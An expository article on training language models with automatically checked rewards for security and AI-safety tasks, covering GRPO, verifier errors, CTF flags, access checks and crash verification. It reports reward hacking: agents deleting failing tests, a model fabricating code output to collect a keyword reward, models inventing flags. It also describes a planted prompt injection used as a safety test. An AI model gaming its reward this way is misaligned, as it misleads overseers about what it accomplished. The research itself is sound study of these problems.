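# Automatically checkable training tasks for security and AI safety

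## Training a model on tasks that a program can grade

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, now do much of this training on tasks that a computer program can score. For example, the program checks whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded is called the verifier.

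Researchers first used this method on mathematics, code and simple formatting instructions. They have since extended it to cybersecurity, where a verifier can test whether an attack on software worked or whether a fix works, and to AI safety, where it can test whether a model followed its instructions while someone tried to persuade it to break them.

The name dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Tulu 3* kept the mathematics of learning from human feedback but replaced the learned scoring model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The gains were modest on a set of school mathematics problems, where the model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent and the 70-billion version stayed at 93.5. A few weeks later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek,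 reported a much larger effect. Over one long run of this training, a model's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

### From an attempt to an update

Suppose a model is trained to repair a bug in a software library. It works in an environment, usually a container, which is an isolated software setting with its own files and tools that the trainers can reset to the same starting state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an environment as an interactive system that defines which actions the model may take and returns observations and rewards. The model opens a file, runs a command, reads the output, edits a line, and runs the command again. One complete try, with all its actions, is called an attempt (also a rollout or trajectory). At the end, the verifier runs the library's tests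 and returns a verdict, normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more probable, without ever showing the model a correct repair.

A single pass or fail carries little information. A pass is much more informative on a task that the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in *DeepSeek-R1*, therefore runs each task many times and compares each attempt with the others in its group. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question.

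Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The mean reward is then 0.25. Subtracting it from each attempt's reward gives that attempt's advantage, which is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model did in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. With k passes among G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Here it is 0.43, so the scaled advantages are +1.73 and −0.58.

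| Passes out of 16 | Mean reward | Each pass, before scaling | Each failure, before scaling | Standard deviation | Each pass, scaled | Each failure, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +0.94 | −0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none |

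The top and bottom rows matter most in practice. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a task once in a hundred tries, all 16 attempts will fail about 85 percent of the time. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated that 44 percent of groups of eight would all pass or all fail on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a variant that discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This restores the signal but requires extra attempts, and it doesn't help with tasks that the model never solves. A training set therefore has to contain tasks of roughly the right difficulty for the model.

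The division by the standard deviation is more contested. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops it because the division changes how much weight hard and easy questions receive. Bay and Yearick proved that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. Other things being equal, a group with 1 pass in 16 therefore produces an update about half as large as an evenly split group does under GRPO, and less than a quarter as large under Dr. GRPO. The choice could matter a good deal on difficult security tasks, where passes are rare.

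Every step in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the model ran forty commands and one of them found the bug, the other thirty-nine get the same credit, and only comparison over many attempts can show which commands were useful. Trainers also usually add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The *Tulu 3* experiments suggest why. As the developers weakened the penalty and the model drifted further, its average score across a wider set of tests typically fell, even though training raised scores on the tasks it targeted.

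### Verifiers, human raters and judging models

In the older way of obtaining a reward, human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Trainers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, assuming that the chance a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' hidden quality scores. The reward model scores the language model during training in place of a person. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that human feedback is noisy, subjective and varies between raters, and that a language model under training may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

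DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without accomplishing the intended task. *DeepSeek-R1* still used one for general helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers with preferences supplied by a language model, and another for harmlessness, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The developers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for longer risked more reward hacking.

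A trainer can also skip the fitting and ask an existing language model to judge an attempt. This is easy to set up and covers tasks for which nobody can write a test, but the judgments are inconsistent. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model whose training included security tasks, notes that a judging model gave different verdicts on the same submission from one run to the next, so the developers ruled it out as a reward.

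A program grades consistently if its environment is stable, and each verdict takes few resources. This matters because training can require millions of verdicts. DeepSeek's first run needed more than five million, with 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps. But a program checks only what its writer specified, so an incorrect solution can pass, and in security this happens in many ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR and lists incorrect solutions that pass the check as the one remaining failure.

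### The vocabulary of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not intend, such as disclosing data or running an outsider's code. The CVE Program and its partner organisations catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, giving each an identifier and a CVE record that describes it, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability and leaves the software working.

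Many of the tasks in this field concern memory errors in programs written in C or C++. For example, a program may write past the end of the space it set aside for some data. Often it keeps running with corrupted data and no visible sign of the error. A sanitizer, which developers build into the program, stops the run at the faulty access and reports the type and location of the error. In fuzzing, a tool searches for such errors automatically by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. A harness is a small piece of code that passes these inputs to the part of the software under test. An input that triggers the flaw when the program runs is called a proof of vulnerability (PoV) or, in some papers, a proof of concept.

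The *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) is the rulebook for a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) competition between automated bug-finding systems. It counts something as a vulnerability only if it allows a crash that an input can reach through a harness. This definition is convenient for automatic checking but rather narrow as an account of security. For example, it excludes a serious flaw that makes a shop's website show one customer's invoices to another without crashing.

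In a capture the flag (CTF) exercise, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and participants solve the challenge by submitting the string. In the attack-and-defence version, each team protects its own services while trying to take flags from the other teams.

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than usual. AI researchers use the word for anything from offensive language to loss of human control over AI, and most of that range includes nothing definite for a program to test. A verifier is better suited to behaviour that leaves clear evidence in the model's replies or the log of its actions. In one task, a model receives a password with the instruction to keep it secret, a user tries to coax it out, and the verifier searches the replies for the password. In another, the model has to summarise a web page in which someone has planted an instruction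 to forward the user's mail, and the verifier checks the log for a sent message. Both tasks rely on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model follows the more trusted source when instructions conflict.

### Contests and software-repair sets

Security had tasks with exact success conditions long before language models existed. The hacker convention DEF CON held the first widely recognised CTF in 1996. Fully automatic scoring came with the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA's *CGC* page describes as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their systems found flaws, wrote patches and attacked one another for nearly twelve hours without human help. DARPA (2016) announced the next day that the winner, Mayhem, had become the first machine invited to the DEF CON CTF.

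Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the scoring, explain in *House Rules* that there were too many submissions for experts to judge, so a machine had to be able to measure every condition. In the final, a PoV counted if it crashed the target with values agreed beforehand in two of the processor's registers, or if it leaked four consecutive bytes from a page of memory whose contents changed at every start. Patches were harder to score because a program that does nothing is secure. The organisers therefore also had to measure whether a patched program still worked, and they had each challenge's author supply a generator that could produce thousands of functional tests. They multiplied the scores for availability, security and finding flaws so that a system could not win on one of them alone.

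Competitors still found gaps in the scoring, and Price and colleagues sum up their design problem with the maxim "you get what you measure." The challenge programs were so small that even a slight increase in memory or running time could ruin a patch's score, so the organisers padded them with useless data and computation to allow some slack. Teams learned to strip out the padding and used the freed memory and running time for generic defences, which masked flaws instead of repairing them as the organisers had wanted.

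The systems of 2016 relied on fuzzing and program analysis, not language models. Training sets for language models came from ordinary software repair. SWE-bench (2023) took real bug reports from GitHub, a code-hosting site, and tested whether a model's fix worked, but as *R2E-Gym* (2025) points out, it had no runnable environments for training. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) supplied 2,438 tasks, each with a Python codebase, a working environment, unit tests and a written description of the problem. Fine-tuning models with these tasks raised the share of problems they solved in two SWE-bench test sets by up to 19 percentage points. *R2E-Gym* addressed the remaining bottleneck, reliance on human-written bug reports and tests, by generating environments synthetically.

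A security task can be built in much the same way from a codebase, an environment and a description of a flaw, with a proof of vulnerability (PoV) or a set of tests replacing the old unit tests. DARPA's AIxCC, whose scored final round opened in June 2025, already used tasks of this form. The projects were real open-source software written in C and Java, and the competing systems could call commercial language models within a fixed budget.

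### Why security looks suited to this training

Security suits this kind of training because known flaws are plentiful and a program can often check success by inspecting the state of a machine. OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, offers tens of thousands of manually confirmed flaws, a volume that according to *MiMo-V2.6* no other kind of security task matches. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a small model that learned to turn an ordinary account on a Linux test system into an administrator's. Its success rate within 20 rounds of interaction rose from 40.8 to 79.2 percent after it imitated a stronger model's successful attempts, and to 93.3 percent after reinforcement learning with a check for administrator access as the reward. Most of that rise came from imitation, and ten of the twelve test scenarios came from families of vulnerability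 that the model had met in training.

Models can still cheat when a program grades their work. In a realistic task, the reward depends not only on a compiler but also on test files, logs and a container in which the model can run commands. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) notes that agents can earn full marks by deleting the tests that fail. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker" and that verifiable rewards effectively remove the risk of reward hacking. The claim about compilers is fair, since persuasive prose won't make broken code compile, but the claim about reward hacking is too strong. The survey also acknowledges elsewhere that a model may satisfy the letter of a check and not its spirit.

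A high pass rate in a test container is stronger evidence of how a model performs there than of how it would perform on a working system. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) finds that controlled settings are safe and give measurable outcomes, but do not fully capture the constraints of production security work.

Even the most mechanical of these checks, whether a program crashed, is less reliable than it looks. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that large C and C++ projects contain dozens of places where some input will cause a crash. A model asked to reproduce one particular flaw may trigger a different one, and a verifier that checks only for a crash will still give it the full reward.

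## What makes a task automatically checkable

Whether a task is checkable depends on how well the verifier fits the instruction, so a definition has to include both.

### Instruction, starting state and verifier

A checkable task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a verifier. The instruction describes the goal in words. The starting state is everything in the environment when an attempt begins, such as files, installed programs and database records. Every attempt must begin from the same state. Otherwise, some attempts in a GRPO group would be easier than others, and comparing them would partly measure luck.

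The verifier takes the result of the attempt and returns 1 or 0. Often it needs only the final state of the environment, but for a task such as keeping a password secret it also needs the log, because leaking a password doesn't change the files. Kang, Suresh and colleagues (*TRACE*, 2026) built customer-service environments in which a generator turns a random seed into user profiles, database records and a matching solution. Their verifier compares the final database with the solution and checks that the model gave the correct final result.

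*UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on a model that operates desktop software, requires at minimum that a task's verifier return 0 on the starting state and 1 on the state that a reference solution produces. If the verifier returned 1 on the starting state, the model would earn the reward for doing nothing. If it returned 0 on the reference solution, it would reject a known success and might well reject every other correct attempt too.

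The condition helps discard broken tasks, but a verifier can meet it and still grade other solutions wrongly. Suppose the task is to repair a web server that crashes on oversized requests, and the verifier sends one oversized request and returns 1 if the server is still running afterwards. It returns 0 on the unrepaired server and 1 on the reference repair, so it meets the condition. But it would also return 1 for a useless server that refuses every request. A verifier that compares the changed file with the reference repair character by character would also meet the condition, but it would reject every correct repair written differently.

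The condition fixes the verifier's verdict on only two end states. *UI-Mate* adds that the reference solution and the verifier can agree and both be wrong if they rest on the same misreading of the instruction. The developers therefore run two further tests. They change a successful end state into a plausible but wrong one, which the verifier should reject, and they construct a different legitimate solution, which it should accept. For the web server, the wrong end state could be the server that refuses everything, and the different solution could be a repair that limits the size of requests elsewhere in the code. Four correct verdicts are better evidence than two, but they are still a small sample of the states that a model can reach in thousands of attempts.

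### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept occurs when the verifier accepts an attempt that did not do the task, such as the server that refuses everything. A false reject occurs when it rejects an attempt that did the task, such as the differently written repair. The false-accept rate is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects.

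Both terms assume that someone has decided what counts as doing the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a correct answer reached through flawed steps. Rewarding that answer is a false accept if the trainers wanted valid reasoning, but it is right if they wanted only the answer.

On difficult tasks, even a small false-accept rate matters because most attempts fail. If 50 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, a verifier that accepts 90 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures will reward, on average, 45 successes and 47.5 failures. Only about 49 percent of the rewarded attempts are real successes. Cutting the false-accept rate to 0.5 percent leaves 4.75 rewarded failures and raises that share to about 90 percent. Eliminating false rejects instead would reward all 50 successes but raise the share to only about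 51 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other success rates, again with a verifier that accepts 90 percent of true successes.

| Attempts that truly succeed | Real share of rewards, 5% false accepts | Real share of rewards, 0.5% false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 5% | 49% | 90% |
| 20% | 82% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

The same verifier can therefore be adequate for a model that solves half its tasks but poor for one that solves only a few percent. This is a problem for security training, where models often pass few tasks.

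Two other properties matter in practice. The first is determinism: a verifier is deterministic if it returns the same verdict every time it runs on the same attempt. A program may not be deterministic, because its tests may depend on timing or on the state of a network. For software-repair tasks with a reference patch, *MiMo-V2.6* requires that some tests fail before the patch and pass after it, that other tests pass both times, and that all of these outcomes stay the same over eight reruns. A deterministic verifier can still be wrong, and if it accepts an incorrect program, it will do so every time it runs. The second property is how much money, time and computing power each verdict takes.

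### Training with a verifier that makes mistakes

A model can still learn when half of its rewards are undeserved. In the example, a true success has a 90 percent chance of a reward and a failure has only a 5 percent chance, so over many attempts, training favours whatever distinguishes the successes.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the theory for random errors. They define J as the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, which is 0.85 in the example. The average advantage of a true success exceeds that of a failure by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability that an attempt fails and η sets the speed of learning, their simplified model of GRPO gives

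dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)².

The sign of J alone determines whether failures become rarer (positive J) or come to dominate (negative J), and training has no systematic effect when J is zero. The size of J/σ affects only the speed. In the example, J/σ is 0.85/0.29, or about 2.9, compared with 4.6 for a perfect verifier. Reducing false accepts to 0.5 percent raises it to 4.1. The loss is greater on harder tasks. If only 1 percent of attempts succeed, a verifier with 5 percent false accepts has a J/σ little more than a third of a perfect verifier's.

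Rad and colleagues found the predicted change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors. At J = 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how much random error a model can tolerate by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests each, and deliberately flipping test results. One setup inverted the results for a whole group of attempts at once, with a fixed probability. Up to a probability of 20 percent, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 that the model reached with correct results. At 30 percent it lost about 2 points, and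 from 40 percent it dropped substantially. The differences of 1 and 2 points are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting a group does so little damage because the expected advantage keeps the right sign as long as the probability of inversion, p, is below one half. Inversion reverses the sign of each advantage A in the group, so the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. Flipping the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, although only two runs support that figure.

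In all of these experiments, the researchers drew the errors afresh each time. Real verifiers tend to repeat their errors, which can change the outcome. Suppose the failures that the verifier accepts in the worked example all share one feature, such as a certain phrase in the model's report, and the verifier accepts every attempt that has it. Attempts with the phrase then earn a reward 100 percent of the time, while honest successes earn one only 90 percent of the time. The false-accept rate still starts at 5 percent, but training now favours the phrase.

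Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training two small models on sums of decimal numbers, for which they knew every correct answer. With a correct verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent. Random verifier errors mostly delayed this improvement. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only slowed training, because one of the models learned to reply in Chinese.

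Repeated false accepts were much worse. When the verifier accepted any reply that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi's review. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for the correct verifier. Replies that began with "Certainly" mostly still did the sum properly, but to use the word "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true advantage of the replies that contain a feature. If the feature is common at the start and this average is negative, rewarding it leads to collapse.

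They also compared two verifiers that accepted near misses. One accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct answer, and the other accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer false accepts at the start but produced worse models, so initial error rates would have been a misleading way to choose between the two. It apparently did worse because it pushed models towards consistently over- or underestimating.

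These errors were artificial, but a study of errors in existing tests is more reassuring. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with roughly a hundred generated tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger set of tests rejected and could confirm only about 48 percent of them as wrong, so the larger set was imperfect too.

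One likely reason these errors did so little harm, when the word "python" ruined a model, is that they gave the model nothing general to learn. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the share of false accepts did not grow during training. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless on the next, whereas a word like "python" works on every task. Zhang's models were small and trained for only 400 steps, so a larger model might still find a pattern.

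Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. I would be cautious about applying the reassuring results to security.

Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most concern mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained a model and examined verifier errors on tasks where the model takes many steps in an environment.

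### Programs, judging models and rubrics

A programmatic verifier applies fixed rules to something definite, such as a file, an exit code or a number, while a judging model reads the attempt and produces an assessment. Programs often err by rejecting correct answers, and judging models by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

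Unit tests are an exception to this pattern. They are programs too, but they mostly err by accepting, because they try only a few inputs. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to expose errors without human judgment. If a reference answer is rewritten without changing its meaning, any verifier that rejects the new version has made a false reject. If the rewrite changes the meaning, any verifier that accepts it has made a false accept. A program's settings also affect how often it errs. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of equivalent rewrites.

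Judging models are most useful where correct answers take many forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that judging models raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84 to 92 percent on one fixed set of mathematics answers, but were easier to exploit during training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong judging model mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye replaced their unit tests with a model that predicted the test results, the trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

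A rubric divides a task into weighted criteria and adds up the results. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used judging models to score medical, legal and financial answers against rubrics. They measured how closely each judge agreed with three leading models, which served as an imperfect reference. Agreement helped to identify very weak judges but did not reliably rank the others. On one set of medical questions, a model trained with GPT oss 20B as its judge scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the reference.

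Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference models, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. At those prices, grading five million attempts, roughly the number in DeepSeek's first run, would cost about $666,000 with Opus and $2,250 with Gemma. Models trained with the Gemma judge came, on average, within 0.010 of the best score in each comparison.

Rubrics can also combine programs with judging models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model is never given the target, so it cannot copy it. A judging model handles the other criteria. The method forbids having a model reduce a complicated opinion to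 "true" for a program to confirm, because the verdict would still be the model's opinion. Compared with ordinary RLVR, the mixed rubric raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

How the parts of a score are combined also matters. For some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies them, as the Cyber Grand Challenge did. The test result, 0 or 1, is multiplied by two quality scores from a grading model. A failed attempt therefore scores zero regardless of the quality of its code, and the grading model affects only the ranking of attempts that passed. A security task could be scored the same way, with a program testing whether the flaw is gone and a grading model assessing the quality of the patch.

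### Hard cases in security

When a model only reports that a function looks vulnerable, a program can compare the report with a label prepared earlier, but it cannot confirm that the flaw exists, because the model has not made anything happen. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a reward of this kind. It measures agreement with labels derived from a teacher model, which cover whether the code is vulnerable, which parts of it are the evidence, and what type of weakness it has. The reward is deterministic and takes little compute, but a correct report loses credit if the label is wrong. Guessing is also a problem, since a blind yes or no is right half the time on a balanced set of examples.

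A crash of unknown cause is better evidence because it is observable. It is enough if the instruction was only to crash the program. If the instruction was to trigger a particular flaw, the verifier must also check that this flaw caused the crash. Otherwise, it could falsely accept an input that crashed the program for another reason.

A verifier that compares reports with a list of known flaws will reject a real flaw that the task's author did not know about, so training will discourage the discoveries a security team would value most. A verifier that tests for a flaw's effect can accept such a flaw without a list. For example, *RECEIPT* (2026) covers flaws that let an attacker run a script in another person's browser. On 27 web applications, 45 percent of reported flaws were real when the model judged itself, compared with 100 percent with the full programmatic verifier. This kind of verifier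 only tests for effects specified in advance, so it will miss flaws with other effects.

The claim that a program has no flaws is the hardest to check, because no number of failed attacks can prove it, though one working attack disproves it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that attacks model-written code and returns "insecure" if an attack works, "secure" if the code survives at least one valid attack, and "no evidence" if none of the attacks gave a usable result.

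During training, however, the system gives the full security reward for both "secure" and "no evidence", because repeatedly penalising correct code would push the model towards defensive programs that do less of what the user wanted. This choice is defensible, but the reward then indicates only that no attack was confirmed, and a model can earn it with code that nobody has managed to test. Formal proof can support a stronger claim, but only about properties that somebody has stated precisely.

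## Checking an attack by running it

Language models tend to declare their own hacking attempts successful, as David Brumley reported in his talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026). Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an executive at Bugcrowd, a security company that supplies training environments to other companies. A more reliable method is to run the attack and have a program check for an effect. The model may submit a secret string, gain access it lacked at the start, or crash the target program. Each effect supports a different conclusion about what the model did.

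### Matching a flag

In a capture the flag (CTF) exercise, the verifier compares the string that the model submits with the secret one. A match is strong evidence that the model reached the secret, because a long random string is hard to guess. It doesn't show whether the model used the weakness that the organisers had in mind.

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) introduced Random-Crypto, an early training set of this kind. Its generator picks one of 50 types of weak encryption scheme, chooses random parameters and encrypts a random flag, so it can produce an almost unlimited number of challenges. The researchers generated 5,000 challenges for training and set aside another 50 hand-validated ones for testing.

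They then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, for about 250 steps, with the ability to run Python code. The share of unseen challenges it solved within eight tries rose from 35 to 88 percent. These figures seem to cover only the easy challenges, since the untrained model solved 10 percent of the full test set with the same tools and number of tries. Allowing eight tries also makes a model look more reliable than it is. A model that solves each challenge 30 percent of the time would solve about 94 percent of them within eight independent tries.

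The flag match was only part of the reward. An attempt earned 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a correctly written request to run code, and 0.1 for an answer in the right format, so it could earn 0.8 without finding the flag. In early experiments with harder challenges, models rarely found the flag and learned to earn the smaller rewards instead, so the researchers trained only on easy challenges. They also deducted reward when the model made up a flag or the output of code it had not run.

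During training, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.9. The share of attempts that found the flag rose from 10 to 30 percent, which accounts for about 0.2 of that increase. The rest came from writing code that ran and formatting answers correctly, most of which the model learned within the first 50 steps. The reward curve would therefore have been a poor guide to how well the model was learning cryptography.

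*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment of 658 real challenges from contests held between 2011 and 2025. Two existing models solved 274 of the challenges. The researchers used the flag match to select successful attempts, kept 486 of them, with at most two per challenge, and trained other models to imitate them. They did not use the flag match as a reward in reinforcement learning.

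The best of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9 percent of the challenges in three test sets, up from 20.3 percent before training. It solved 83.5 percent of a set for high-school students, but 10.4 percent of a university-level set and 17.5 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional contests. The verified attempts were an efficient source of training data, since Cyber-Zero, a comparable model trained on 9,464 synthetic attempts, solved only slightly more, 33.4 percent.

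CTF-Dojo also shows how matching a flag can go wrong. Some of its challenges have a fixed flag, which the verifier stores as a hash, a fingerprint that lets it recognise the flag without storing the flag itself. People captured and encoded these flags by hand, and Zhuo and colleagues found four faulty challenges in the collection. Such an error can make the verifier reject the correct flag. A fixed flag may also appear in a published solution, so a model could submit it from memory.

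Other challenges generate a new flag when the environment starts, and the researchers made sure that each attempt at these had its own flag. A model can't solve such a challenge by memorising the flag, but it may still remember the method from a published solution. The researchers gave models published solutions with the flags removed as hints while collecting attempts, then deleted the hints from the training data.

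Leading models have surpassed both results. In the Random-Crypto study itself, OpenAI's o3 solved 92 percent of the full test set within eight tries, without special training. On Cybench, the CTF-Dojo model solved 17.5 percent of the challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's technical report for Mythos Preview. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its strongest models.

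Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that testing companies were moving to harder goals, such as reaching a restricted network. Tasks that a model always solves are no longer useful for training either.

### Confirming access

In some tasks, the model must gain access to a system. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, for example, a small model had to become the administrator of a Linux test system. Before each run, the researchers' software places a new random secret in a file that belongs to the administrator, and the verifier uses that secret to confirm success. Because the secret changes every time, the model can't have memorised it, so a match shows that the model gained administrator access during that run.

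The model's success rate rose from 40.8 percent before training to 93.3 percent after it. The final figure comes from ten runs on each of 12 scenarios. All eight failures came from the one scenario whose family of vulnerability the researchers had withheld from training, where the model succeeded in only two runs. The training therefore worked very well for familiar kinds of vulnerability but transferred poorly to an unfamiliar one. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger general model, succeeded in all 120 runs without this training.

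In the failed runs, the model usually became administrator inside a container it had started itself, but not on the target machine. A verifier that checked only whether the model had administrator rights somewhere could have accepted these runs. Basing the verdict on a secret on the target machine avoided this mistake.

A reward can be poor even when the check correctly identifies successful attacks. The researchers added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, which only successful attempts could earn. With the bonus, success on unseen practice systems peaked at 90 percent and fell to 75 percent by the end of training, compared with 83 percent without it. Success on the training systems stayed high throughout. Models trained with the bonus often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before seeing any evidence that those attacks would work.

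An access check doesn't show which weakness the model used. This usually doesn't matter, since the instruction was only to get in. It matters much more when the goal is to trigger a particular flaw and the only evidence is a crash.

### What a crash establishes

A crash shows that an input made the program misbehave, which is a weaker result than control of the program or access to its data. *CyberBinGym* (2026) checked for both crashes and working attacks on the same 100 tasks, which were based on real vulnerabilities. The models received a patched and an unpatched version of a compiled program, without source code, and had to work out what the patch had fixed. The strongest model triggered the flaw in 88 percent of the tasks but turned it into a working attack that retrieved a flag in only 20 percent.

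*Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which shows a flaw in isolation, from a proof of exploitability, which shows what an attacker could do to a deployed system. A crash in a test harness may not prove exploitability, because the harness may need privileges that an attacker would not have, other defences may stop the attack, or the error may be too small to use, such as reading a single byte too far. Sanitizers also detect only certain classes of flaw, so a verifier that relies on them will miss others.

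Brumley arranges the possible outcomes as steps, from finding a flaw, to crashing the program, to reading and writing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. Each step needs its own verifier. For the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Brumley's group divided these steps into 16 capabilities. This target is so difficult that if only the last step were checked, most attempts would fail and the result wouldn't show where they had stopped.

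Crashes are still attractive for training because there are so many known examples. But the instruction usually names one flaw, so the verifier has to determine which flaw the model triggered.

### Running the input on two versions

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known set of such tasks. It covers 1,507 real flaws that the OSS-Fuzz service found in 188 software projects. In the main setting, the model receives the source code and a short description of the flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. The model can test its inputs on the flawed version and read the output. Other settings make the task harder by withholding the description, or easier by adding the record of a known crash and then also the patch.

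The verifier uses a differential check. It runs the model's input on the version from just before the patch and on the version from just after it, both with sanitizers. If V is the flawed version and F the fixed one, the verdict on an input p is

verdict(p) = 1 if p crashes V and does not crash F, and 0 otherwise.

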